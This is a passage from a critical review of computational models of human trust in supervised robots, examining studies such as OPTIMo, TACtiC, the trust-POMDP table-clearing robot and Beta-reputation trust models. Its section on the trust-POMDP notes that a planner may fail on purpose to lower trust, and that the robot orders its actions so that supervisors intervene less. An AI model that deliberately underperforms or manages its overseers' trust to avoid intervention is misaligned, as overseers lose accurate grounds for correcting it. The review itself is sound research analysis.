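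The model predicted whether the supervisor intervened in a window from the robot's performance and any button press in that same window, along with earlier evidence other than interventions. These predictions are therefore not forecasts, because a robot that had to act before the supervisor would not yet have the current window's data. Xu also did not compare the intervention predictions with those of a trust-free model, such as a logistic curve based directly on performance and task switches, so the results don't show whether the hidden trust variable helps to predict interventions.

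Xu compared OPTIMo's predictions of trust ratings with those of other models, including Lee and Moray's time-series equation (ARMAV). The table gives the average error across the 21 participants and the number whose predicted and reported trust correlated significantly.

| Model | Average error | Significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 3-second windows | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, session-long windows | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
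| ARMAV, fitted to each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| The same, with an outside measure of performance | 0.27 | 2 of 21 |
| ARMAV, fitted to everyone together, with the outside measure | 0.14 | not applicable |
| Running sum of button presses | not applicable | 8 of 21 |

OPTIMo was far more accurate than the versions of ARMAV fitted to one person, but those had only five ratings for estimating all their coefficients. The version fitted to everyone had more data and did slightly better than OPTIMo with three-second windows. It also used information a working robot would lack, the share of time in which the correct boundary was out of the camera's view. A simple running sum of trust button presses, the idea behind the area under the trust curve, tracked the ratings of one more participant than OPTIMo did.

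Five ratings per person can't show much about how well a model follows changes in trust. Seven of the 21 participants passed Xu's lenient significance test, more than the two or so expected by chance, but two thirds of the group did not. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to pass even this test, so the averages of 0.88 and 0.90 that Xu reports for those who passed are high largely because of the cut-off. For the participant with the published weights, Xu reports a correlation of 0.91 with a p-value below 0.01, but five independent ratings would give a p-value of about 0.03.

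The error of 0.12 or 0.16 is more informative, since it draws on all 105 test ratings. But the comparison leaves out the simplest guess, that each person's trust stays where it was at the end of training. This guess might do well, because people differed widely in how much they trusted the robot. Xu also chose the spread σ by comparing errors on the same 21 people, which may make the results look slightly better than they would be for other people.

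All these ratings came at the end of sessions, so they test the trust estimate at only five moments. Between those moments, only the interventions and button presses support the estimate. Guo and Yang later compared their own model with OPTIMo, but they removed the intervention input, so their result does not test OPTIMo's use of interventions.

### Interventions for other reasons

Xu's robot learned from corrections, so supervisors had a reason to steer that had little to do with distrust. In a later study, Xu closely examined one participant's record and found that most of the interventions were meant to teach the robot each new boundary. Several people also kept steering while the robot was following the boundary very well. OPTIMo can model such habits as personal bias, and it predicts interventions when the task switches, but it has no variable for teaching that continues after the switch.

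Robot swarms have a similar problem, because an operator may give a command simply to search somewhere else. Li (2019), in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, studied 20 people who guided 32 simulated robots in a search for hidden targets. They directed the swarm by dragging a line on the screen and reported their trust with a slider at least every 30 seconds. Li applied a rule from earlier research, counting short lines as interventions that correct the swarm's heading and long lines as commands that send it to a new area.

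Trust was slightly lower when people gave corrections, as the rule implies. On a scale from −10 to 10, it averaged 4.8 for corrections and 5.1 for other commands under manual control, and 3.4 and 4.0 when the operator shared control with a search program. The differences were highly significant in Li's test, but the test treated more than a million slider readings from 20 people as independent. Since the slider barely changes from one sixtieth of a second to the next, the test greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

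Li also compared a network of OPTIMo's type with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the network's average error was between 0.23 and 0.26, while the Kalman filter's was between 0.10 and 0.12. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar improvement with another method, which cut an existing model's error by up to 39.6 percent.

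Li attributes the network's poor result to several factors, including the lack of trust buttons in the swarm study, the network's inability to use trust ratings during the test, and interventions being rarer than in Xu's data. Li also helped the Kalman filter by giving it each person's average trust from earlier trials. But the network was no more accurate in trials where people could give commands (an error of 0.23 or 0.26) than in fully autonomous trials, where they couldn't (0.25). Interventions therefore seem to have added little to its estimates, at least in this task, and much of OPTIMo's accuracy in Xu's study may have come from the trust buttons.

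Other researchers extended OPTIMo to teams of robots. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines it with Lee and Moray's equation to include the human's performance as well as the robot's. In this model, an intervention is a switch between manual and autonomous control.

### A robot that slows down when trust drops

Xu estimated trust every few seconds so that a robot could respond before its supervisor gave up on it. In this response, called Trust-Aware Conservative Control (TACtiC), the robot slows down and steers more smoothly when estimated trust drops sharply. This is meant to look like hesitation, prompting the supervisor to help, and to dampen jerky movements caused by a blurry image.

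The trigger compares the latest estimate of trust with the previous five, which cover 15 seconds. If trust has just fallen, the robot computes how far it is below the highest of them:

$$\delta_k = \hat t_k - \max(\hat t_{k-5}, \ldots, \hat t_{k-1})$$

If trust has just risen, it uses the lowest of the five instead. Suppose the last five estimates were 0.80, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the new one is 0.77. Then δ is −0.04, and the robot slows down if the supervisor's threshold is −0.03. It returns to normal when δ rises past a second threshold.

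Both thresholds come from the person's own training data. Xu finds the largest drop in estimated trust during each of the person's interventions and takes the median of these drops as the lower threshold. The upper threshold is the median of the largest rises between an intervention and the next press of "trust gained". Because interventions lower the estimate, the robot will often slow down only after the supervisor has begun to steer.

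Xu tested TACtiC with 46 people, most of them graduate students in robotics, who supervised the simulated drone. Each of them first completed five sessions to train a personal OPTIMo model. They then worked with three versions of the robot in random order, without knowing which was which:

- The strongly conservative version cut its speed to 60 percent after a drop in trust and smoothed its steering heavily.
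- The mildly conservative version cut its speed to 80 percent and smoothed its steering half as much.
- The baseline version did not estimate trust or change its behaviour in response to it.

All three learned from the supervisor's corrections. OPTIMo's accuracy on interventions was 78 percent in the training sessions and 73 percent in the later ones, again reported without a base rate. Its error on trust ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.14. These figures are close to those from the earlier study, although the new participants had less experience with robots.

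On average, both conservative versions covered more of the boundary than the baseline and needed fewer interventions, and people found them more cooperative. People trusted the mild version most and the strong version least, and many said the strong one was frustratingly slow. But none of these measures on its own differed significantly between the versions.

Xu then ranked the three versions for each participant. The mild version came first on average when coverage and interventions were combined, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.061). It also came first when perceived cooperation and trust were combined, and those differences were significant (p = 0.003). Xu considers both hypotheses confirmed, that the mild version makes the team more efficient and that people prefer it, but by the usual standard the study supports only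 the second.

Even this preference may have little to do with the trust model. The baseline lacked the slowing and smoothing as well as the trust estimates, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Several participants praised the conservative versions for following a curvy coastline without turning into every inlet, which smoother steering alone could achieve. A fairer test would include a robot that slowed down as often but at random, or one that slowed down after every intervention without estimating trust.

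Twelve of the participants also tried the system in a real vehicle at the Canadian Space Agency. They sat in the passenger seat while the robot drove around a one-kilometre gravel track at up to 20 kilometres per hour, past a ditch, sheds and parked cars. Xu compared only the mild version with the baseline, and reused the OPTIMo models trained on each person's drone sessions.

The models still worked on the new task, but less accurately. Accuracy was 69 percent for interventions and 50 percent for button presses, while the error on trust ratings rose to 0.21. Xu suspects that people were more cautious inside a vehicle worth over a million dollars. Only four of the twelve participants felt comfortable enough to reach full speed.

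With the mild version, people finished the course somewhat faster on average and gave higher ratings for trust and cooperation, but they intervened about as often as with the baseline. None of the differences was significant, either on single measures or in the combined rankings (p = 0.564 for completion time and interventions, and 0.248 for cooperation and trust). Xu partly attributes this to the small number of participants and sessions. The two versions also behaved identically for most of the drive, because the mild one changed its driving only after a marked drop in trust.

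## 2018: a robot that plans around human trust

Xu's drone slowed down only after its estimate of trust had dropped. A robot that plans ahead can try to raise trust before it needs that trust. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a robot for the table-clearing task. A longer journal version by Chen and colleagues adds data on how people react when the arm fails.

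In two experiments, the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, and people stopped it less often than they stopped a robot that began with the glass. It is less clear whether the robot needed a trust variable to get this result.

### The task as a trust-POMDP

Chen and colleagues write their assumption that trust, θ, can stand in for the whole history, h, as follows. Here x is the state of the table, aᴿ is the robot's action, and aᴴ is the person's choice to stay put or intervene:

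$$P(a^H \mid x, a^R, h) \approx P(a^H \mid x, a^R, \theta)$$

The planner's state is then the pair (x, θ). The robot can see x, which records the objects still on the table. It cannot see θ, a whole number from 1 to 7, so it keeps a belief made up of seven probabilities. After each step the table changes, trust moves according to what happened, and the team scores points:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
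|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping a sealed bottle costs nothing because the person can pick it up. An intervention scores zero even though the object ends up safely on the tray, because it takes human effort that a success would have saved. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total, where each later step counts for 1 percent less than the one before:

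$$\max_{\pi}\; E\Big[\sum_t 0.99^t\, r(x_t, a^R_t, a^H_t)\Big]$$

Trust itself adds nothing to the score, so the robot builds trust only when doing so should raise the score. In some versions of the task, the best policy is to fail on purpose to lower the human's trust.

### Learning how trust changes

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant read how points were scored, answered Muir's four trust questions and watched a video of the arm reaching for an object. They chose whether to intervene, watched a second video showing the result and rated their trust again, and so on until the table was clear. In half of the trials, the arm took the objects in an order from a preset list, which included taking the glass early and taking it late. The order was random in the other half.

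The arm always succeeded in the first session, which produced usable data from 76 people. The journal version added a second session, in which the arm usually failed, bringing the total to 222 people.

The trust dynamics model is a normal distribution whose centre depends on the previous level of trust:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim N(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\; \sigma_e^2)$$

The subscript e identifies the event and the object involved, so a success with a bottle has different coefficients from an intervention at the glass. If α is below 1, repeated successes raise trust by less and less until it settles at β/(1 − α). In Xu's OPTIMo, a success adds the same amount at any trust level, so repeated successes push trust to the end of the scale.

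With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.3 for a success, trust that starts at 5 rises to 5.3, 5.54, 5.73 and 5.89 over four successes, and approaches 6.5 if the successes continue. The planner uses only whole-number trust levels, so it converts each normal curve into seven probabilities that add up to one. For a curve with a centre of 5.3 and a spread of 0.7, the probability is 10 percent for a trust level of 4, 52 percent for 5, 35 percent for 6 and 3 percent for 7.

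In the data, trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly after interventions. People with high trust lost more trust after a failure than people with low trust, and gained less after a success. This is partly due to the scale, since someone who already answers 7 cannot go higher.

### From trust to an intervention

The trust-behaviour model has two steps. Trust first determines how likely the person thinks the arm is to succeed with object j, and this perceived chance, b, then determines how likely they are to stay put:

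$$b_j = S(\gamma_j\,\theta + \eta_j)$$

$$P(\text{stay put}) = S\big(b_j\, r^S_j + (1 - b_j)\, r^F_j\big)$$

S is the logistic curve that OPTIMo also uses, and rˢ and rᶠ are the points for a success and a failure. The expression inside the second S is the number of points the person expects if they let the arm try. It is 3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9 for the glass, 6b − 4 for the can, and b for a bottle.

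An intervention at the glass is therefore as likely as not when b is 0.75, the break-even chance for someone who cares only about points. People in the model do not switch abruptly at that value. They become steadily more likely to stay put as the expected score rises. These are the predicted chances of an intervention:

| Perceived chance of success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 73% | 95% |
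| 75% | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 20% | 14% |
| 100% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

The glass column changes most because so many points are at stake. With invented values of γ = 0.6 and η = −1.8 for the glass, a person whose trust is 3 believes the arm has an even chance of succeeding and stops it 95 percent of the time. The stopping rate falls to 44 percent at a trust of 5 and 12 percent at a trust of 7.

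The bottle column is odd because people can never lose points by letting the arm try a bottle, yet the formula predicts that they will stop it at least 27 percent of the time, and half of the time if they are sure it will fail. In the later experiments, participants let the arm try the bottles even when their trust was low.

The formula also fits poorly with the curves that Chen and colleagues plotted from it. They describe the predicted intervention rate as highest for the glass, lower for the can and lowest for the bottle. The printed equations can produce that order only while the perceived chance of success with the can and the glass stays below about 83 percent. Above that, the equations predict a lower intervention rate for either object than the lowest rate possible for the bottle.

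The problem probably comes from treating one point as exactly one unit on the logistic curve. Models of this type often include a coefficient for how strongly people respond to rewards. With a coefficient of 4, the lowest possible rate for a bottle would be 2 percent instead of 27, but it would also make people switch more sharply at the glass.

### Does trust improve the fit?

Chen and colleagues compared this model with a trust-free one, which keeps the second equation but assumes that people's perceived chance of success for each object stays fixed, whatever happens during the task.

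Chen and colleagues compared the models' fit by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed data. Values closer to zero are better. The model with trust scored −153.37 and the model without it scored −156.40, which they take as support for including trust.

The journal version gives 222 data points for learning the models, but these two figures cannot cover all of them. Even if nobody had ever intervened, the printed formula would give each choice not to intervene a probability of at most 73 percent, so the log-likelihood for 222 people with three bottles each would be about −209 at best. The 2018 conference paper by Chen and colleagues prints the same two figures for its 76 participants, so they almost certainly describe only the first session, in which the arm never failed.

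Neither version states how many decisions the figures cover. If each of the 76 people made five, for a total of 380, the model with trust gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 66.8 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for the model without trust.

Neither version tests whether a gap of this size could arise by chance. The trust-free model has three behavioural parameters, one for each type of object, and the model with trust has six. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit somewhat. A likelihood-ratio test allows for this by comparing twice the gap of 3.03 with the values expected if the three extra parameters had no real effect. This rough calculation gives p ≈ 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the spread of the questionnaire error counts as a fourth extra parameter, p is about 0.19.

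This calculation assumes that both figures are the best each model can achieve on the same decisions. They may not be, because Chen and colleagues used a sampling method that produces a range of plausible parameter values rather than a single best set. If the figure for the model with trust also includes the probability of the questionnaire answers, the two figures are not comparable. A test on new people would have avoided most of these problems, but neither version reports such a test.

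The model with trust had another advantage in this comparison because it used the trust ratings participants gave just before each choice. In actual use, a robot would have to use its own, less accurate estimate of trust.

The comparison also doesn't show that a person becomes less likely to intervene as their trust rises. The same gap in fit could arise if some people give high ratings and rarely intervene throughout, while others give low ratings and often intervene. Building trust helps the robot only if a change in one person's trust changes how likely that person is to intervene. Chen and colleagues attribute the low likelihoods to large differences between people, and acknowledge that a model adapted to different types of people would suit the task better than one model for everyone.

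Later work supports the general direction. *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), the study with the grocery robot, estimated that most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, especially on complex tasks.

### How the robot finds its policy

A policy has to give an action for every belief the robot might hold, and there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over seven levels of trust. Chen and colleagues used an approximate algorithm called SARSOP, which one of them, David Hsu, had helped develop. According to Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee in *SARSOP* (2008), the best earlier exact algorithms could take hours on problems with only a dozen states.

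SARSOP saves time by concentrating on beliefs that the robot could reach by acting well. It starts from the robot's initial belief and grows a tree in which each branch is an action followed by something the robot might observe. At every belief in the tree, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the score still to come. If the upper limit for one action is below the lower limit for another, SARSOP prunes the first action's branch. It passes improved estimates from the remaining branches back to the initial belief until the two limits there nearly meet.

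The resulting policy is a list of vectors, each tied to an action and holding the expected score for every possible state. The robot takes the action whose vector has the highest average score under its current belief. Suppose, to simplify, that trust is either high or low. Reaching for the glass now is worth 7 points if trust is high and 3 if it is low, while starting with a bottle is worth 6.5 if trust is high and 5 if it is low. The robot should reach for the glass only if it is more than 80 percent sure that trust is high.

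The method does not scale far. Chen and colleagues put the number of states at 4 to the power of the number of objects, and SARSOP can handle roughly 100,000 states, or about nine objects. For larger tasks they suggest online planners, which look ahead only from the robot's current belief and repeat the search after every step. One of these, DESPOT, has run three times a second in a self-driving vehicle among pedestrians.

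### Bottles first

The resulting policy was to clear the three bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass. Starting with the bottles helps because people seldom stop the arm from taking them, so even a distrustful person is likely to see it succeed. Trust should then be higher by the time the arm reaches for the glass.

With the invented values above, a person whose trust is at its starting value of 5 stops the arm at the glass 44 percent of the time, and the glass is worth 1.7 points on average. After four successes have raised trust to 5.9, the person stops the arm there 23 percent of the time, and the glass is worth 2.3 points on average.

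If nobody ever intervened, taking the glass last instead of first would lower the discounted total only slightly, from 7.89 points to 7.79. Taking the bottles first is therefore worthwhile if it makes an intervention at the glass even a few percentage points less likely. To choose this order, the planner needs only a model in which trust rises after successes and makes people less likely to stop the arm at risky objects, even if the model is otherwise inaccurate.

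Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one they call myopic, which planned with the trust-free model and took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. In the trust-free model, the chance of an intervention at each object does not depend on when the arm reaches for it. If later points counted in full, all 20 possible orders would therefore earn the same number of points, including the best and worst orders for a nervous newcomer. The myopic robot started with the glass only because a 1 percent discount on later points made that order better by about a tenth of a point.

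### Two experiments

The online experiment used the same videos and questionnaire as the data collection. After excluding 7 people for incomplete data or a failed attention check, Chen and colleagues had 101 participants with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one. In the second experiment, 20 people from their university worked with a real arm, ten with each version. To intervene, they pressed a button to stop the arm and then removed the object themselves. The robot had no access to the trust ratings, and it succeeded whenever people did not intervene.

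The table compares the trust-POMDP robot with the myopic one. The effect size is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Interventions at the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions at the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Effect size for team score | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| F statistic for team score | 7.81 | 11.22 |
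| p-value for team score | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The drops in interventions are relative, so a fall from 40 to 20 percent counts as a 50 percent drop. Each person faced the glass once and each group had ten people, so a 71 percent drop must mean seven interventions with the myopic robot and two with the robot that planned around trust. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.07. The evidence from the real robot is stronger for the total score, which also includes the can and the bottles.

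Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the laboratory because some online participants did not pay full attention, and because watching a video differs from standing next to a robot that may break a glass. The small sample also leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5.

### Trust or just a better order

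People could have stopped the arm less often at the end for reasons other than trust, such as getting used to watching it or growing tired of intervening. Since the arm never failed, they might also have concluded that it wouldn't drop the glass, and a model without trust could represent this by counting successes. To separate the value of planning from the value of the order, the experiments would have needed a third robot that had no model of trust and always took the safest objects first. That simple rule would have produced the same order as the planner in this task.

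In the earlier text of the journal version, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the two groups, although people with the trust-POMDP robot had intervened less and so had seen it succeed more often. This seems to count against the explanation that the robot performs better by building trust, but the ratings are not conclusive.

But the robot can benefit from better timing without producing more trust overall. In both groups, trust rose as the task went on. The myopic robot reached for the glass at the first step, when trust was lowest, while the other robot waited until the fifth. Even if the two groups had given identical trust ratings throughout, the robot that waited would have met less resistance when it reached for the glass.

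The similar ratings are hard to reconcile with the trust dynamics model, in which a success raises trust and an intervention leaves it unchanged or slightly lower. Under this model, people who intervened more should have ended up with less trust. Chen and colleagues argue that early successes affect trust more than later ones, an example of the primacy effect. Participants who let the myopic robot take the glass or the can at the start gained a lot of trust, which on average offset the lower trust of those who had intervened.

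Their data show larger gains in trust after early successes, most clearly for the can and the glass with the real robot. But in that experiment, the myopic robot made all the early attempts at either object and the other robot made all the late ones, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the groups. The samples are also very small. If seven of the ten people with the myopic robot stopped it at the glass, only three saw it succeed there at the first step, and those three were also the people most willing to take the risk.

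Chen and colleagues nevertheless refitted the trust dynamics to these 20 people, with separate coefficients for the first two steps and the last three. Under the new coefficients, an early success with the can seemed to raise trust much more than a late one, so the planner moved the can from the fourth step to the second. They showed this order in a sample run of the model but did not test it with people.

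A robot that maximised only trust would have been another useful comparison. In the conference paper, Chen and colleagues note that it would behave much like theirs on this table, and that their samples were too small to detect a difference. They instead ran 10,000 simulations, in which the trust-POMDP scored higher (p < 0.001). With that many runs, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, and the reported statistic implies a gap of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The simulated people also followed the fitted model exactly, so the simulations did not test whether real people would behave as it predicts.

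Regular trust ratings for fitting the model would be hard to collect outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues also set the points by hand, which they acknowledge may be hard to do. Their model uses a single trust score for everything the arm does, so three successes with plastic bottles raise the predicted chance that a person will let the arm take the wine glass, even if that person sees no connection between gripping one and gripping the other.

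## 2020 to 2025: predicting trust from the robot's successes and failures

Chen and colleagues asked people to rate their trust after every object to learn how trust changes. In 2020 Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan published a simpler trust dynamics model. It estimates one person's trust by counting the robot's successes and failures, and needs ratings only at the start and occasionally afterwards. It has no trust-behaviour model.

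### Two running totals

Guo and Yang keep one running total, α, for good experiences with the robot and another, β, for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight, w_f, to β. Trust, t, then follows a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the range from 0 to 1. The predicted trust is the mean of this curve:

$$t_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i), \qquad \hat t_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

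Four numbers describe each person: the two weights and the two starting totals, which represent the person's prior opinion of such machines. Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure as an illustration. If the totals start at 60 and 40, predicted trust is 60/100, or 0.60. A success raises it to 80/120, or 0.67, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40.

Writing D for the sum of the two totals before the task, the change in predicted trust is:

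$$\text{success: } +\frac{w_s}{D + w_s}\,(1 - \hat t) \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } -\frac{w_f}{D + w_f}\,\hat t$$

A success raises trust by a fraction of the difference between its current level and full trust, and a failure lowers trust by a fraction of its current level.

Guo and Yang chose this form to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments. The first is continuity, meaning that trust now depends on trust a moment ago, as in Lee and Moray's time-series equation. Each formula includes this dependence by adding a step to the previous value.

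Second, failures affect trust more than successes do. In the model, once the totals are large, this is true only when trust is above w_s/(w_s + w_f), which is 0.29 for weights of 20 and 50. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so a person whose trust is above that still loses more from a failure than they gain from a success.

The third finding is that trust stabilises as a person gets to know a robot. The totals can only grow, so each new experience counts for less. With totals of 600 and 400, trust is again 0.60, but a success now raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting totals eventually stop mattering and trust settles at:

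$$\hat t_\infty = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1 - r)\,w_f}$$

With weights of 20 and 50, settled trust is 0.78 for a robot that is 90 percent reliable, 0.62 at 80 percent and 0.48 at 70 percent. It equals the robot's reliability only if the two weights are equal. People's ratings have shown a similar pattern. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people did a picture-memory task with an automated adviser. After 40 trials, their average trust was 82 out of 100 when the adviser was 90 percent reliable, 74 at 80 percent and 57 at 70 percent.

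The model only adds up experiences, so their order doesn't affect the final estimate, and two failures at the start of ten tasks give the same result as two at the end. The model also adapts slowly when the robot improves, because old failures stay in the total permanently. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the robot's ability is constant and the result of each task is known right after it. The second assumption fails whenever a supervisor intervenes before the robot has finished its attempt.

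### The test on 39 people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, whose simulated drones looked for threats over 100 trials and were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. For each person, they used the other 38 people's data to estimate which values of the model's four numbers were common, and took that as their starting assumption about the person. After each of 10 training trials and every tenth trial from then on, they used the person's trust rating to refine the four numbers. The model predicted the ratings in between.

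On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072. Lee and Moray's equation (ARMAV) had an error of 0.101 and Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo had one of 0.139. Both differences were statistically significant. Asking for ratings more often made the predictions better, but not by much:

| Ratings after training | Ratings used by the end | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 trials | 54 | 0.059 |
| Every 5 trials | 27 | 0.064 |
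| Every 10 trials | 18 | 0.072 |
| Every 25 trials | 13 | 0.085 |

Collecting four times as many ratings reduced the error by less than a third. Lengthening the training from 5 to 40 trials, with a rating every ten trials afterward, reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068.

The comparison is weak evidence about OPTIMo as Xu designed it, because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' record of successes and failures. Without data from interventions or trust buttons, OPTIMo has little to keep its estimate from drifting to one end of the scale. Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage to its trust estimate levelling off. The result therefore supports a trust dynamics model that stabilises over one that does not, but it doesn't show whether counting successes is better than observing the supervisor's behaviour.

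Guo and Yang also do not report how a simpler program that repeated each person's last rating would have scored. It might have done well, since most participants' trust varied at first and then settled. Every score is an error in predicting ratings, so none measures how well a model predicts interventions.

The error also rose in a different task. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protected a soldier from harm but took about ten seconds to deploy. Bhat and colleagues counted the drone's advice as a success if following it earned more than doing the opposite, so sensible advice to send the vehicle counted as a failure whenever the house turned out to be empty. The typical error was 0.127.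 For the trust-behaviour model used in the drone's planning, they assumed that a person whose trust is 0.7 follows the advice 70 percent of the time.

### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

The model predicted trust much more accurately for some people than for others. Guo and Yang sorted their participants with k-means clustering, which divides data points into a chosen number of groups of similar points. They grouped people by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's error for them, and chose three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicted. "Disbelievers" rated their trust close to zero almost throughout. "Oscillators" had trust that swung widely from trial to trial.

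Bhat and colleagues found the same three groups. So did Chung and Yang (2024) in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, which studied 130 people using a threat detector that was only 62 to 70 percent reliable. All three studies sorted people by the same two features, which makes their agreement less impressive. One feature is the model's prediction error, so an oscillator is more or less by definition someone whose trust the model predicts badly.

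Chung and Yang tested whether the types behave differently. Their participants performed a joystick task while the detector announced "danger" or "clear", and could either follow the announcement without checking it or switch screens to check. Checking takes a similar amount of attention to intervening, though it isn't an intervention. The table gives the fitted weights and how often each group followed the detector without checking.

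| Type | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

Disbelievers checked far more often than the others. They were also more confident in their own performance than the Bayesian decision makers, which recalls Lee and Moray's finding that people compare trust with self-confidence. Oscillators behaved almost exactly like Bayesian decision makers. People's behaviour in this experiment differed according to their average trust in the detector, and how that trust rose and fell seems to have mattered little.

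The oscillators' tiny weights come from a weakness in the model. The two totals determine both how fast trust changes and how widely ratings can scatter around the prediction. For people whose ratings swing a lot, the best fit has small totals (about 7 at the start, against 360 for Bayesian decision makers), because small totals allow for more scatter. The fitted model then treats nearly all the swings as noise. Some of these people may have been reacting strongly to every failure and recovering quickly, but the model cannot represent someone who keeps doing that, because its steps must shrink over time.

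A robot would ideally know a new supervisor's type in advance. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics, found that seven differed between the types, and used those seven to predict a person's type with 70 percent accuracy. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would also be right 70 percent of the time, because 91 of the 130 people were that type, but unlike the prediction, it would never identify any disbelievers or oscillators. However, Chung and Yang chose the seven characteristics using everyone's data, including the people they later tested on, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

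### Types that help to predict takeovers

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sorting people into types helps to predict interventions. Participants watched online recordings of a simulated automated car passing through ten intersections. They pressed the space bar when they would have taken over, and rated their trust after each intersection. Liu and colleagues sorted 138 of the participants into two groups, 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical". The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster when the car braked late.

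They then fitted one model to everyone and a separate model to each group. In the better of their two model designs, using separate models cut the squared error on trust ratings by 31 percent. For takeovers, they report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted takeovers that happened with the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted, and is 1 for a perfect model. The single model scored 0.423, while the separate models scored 0.468 for the confident group and 0.650 for the skeptical group. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style instead did not really improve the predictions.

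The F1 scores are hard to compare across groups because a high score is easier to get when takeovers are common. A program that always predicts a takeover would score 0.46 if people took over at 30 percent of intersections and 0.67 if they did so at half of them. Skeptical people may well have taken over more often, but Liu and colleagues do not report the rates. They also sorted people using ratings from the whole drive, including how much they trusted the car at intersections where they took over. Much less information would be available for assigning a new driver to a group.

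### Learning from a teammate, and within a task

The mathematics of the Beta model comes from reputation systems for online trade, where buyers can learn about a seller from other people's purchases. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) applied that idea to teams in which two people share two drones. If a teammate reports more trust in a drone than you have, the model raises your total of good experiences with that drone in proportion to both the difference and your trust in the teammate. If the teammate reports less trust, the model raises your total of bad experiences in the same way.

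With 15 pairs of people, this model had a typical error of 0.057 for a drone that was 90 percent accurate and 0.082 for one that was 60 percent accurate. A version that ignored the teammate's reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Each model was fitted to the same ratings used to calculate its errors, and the model that includes the reports has six adjustable numbers per person and drone instead of four, so its errors were bound to be somewhat lower.

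The original model changes its estimate only when a task ends, too late for the robot to respond by slowing down or apologising during the task. Resul Dagdanov and colleagues, in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, instead update the totals at each of 20 steps while a robot arm carries a tile around an obstacle. A person first guides the arm by hand to demonstrate the task, and the robot learns from these demonstrations to score every movement between −1 and 1. Movements that score above a threshold add to the good total, the rest add to the bad total, and older experience gradually counts for less.

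They tested this on one person, a 25-year-old man who had worked with robots. Over five runs, the average error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the original model. The original was more accurate in the first two runs but much less accurate in the other three, when the participant reported high distrust. Fading alone could explain that, without the finer steps, because it lets recent failures outweigh earlier successes. The participant rated his trust only at the end of each run, so the experiment did not test the estimates made during a run.

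Dagdanov and colleagues fitted weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, which they report as agreeing with earlier evidence that failures count more. Their formula itself gives failures much of this extra effect, because it multiplies the success weight by the movement's score, which is at most 1, and the failure weight by a factor between 1 and 2.7. Even with equal weights, a bad movement would add at least as much to the failure total as a good movement would add to the success total.

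### A model that switches between good and bad spells

Daniel Williams and colleagues took a different approach in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. They kept a linear rule of the older kind but gave it two sets of coefficients, one for when the robots are doing badly and one for when they are doing well:

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

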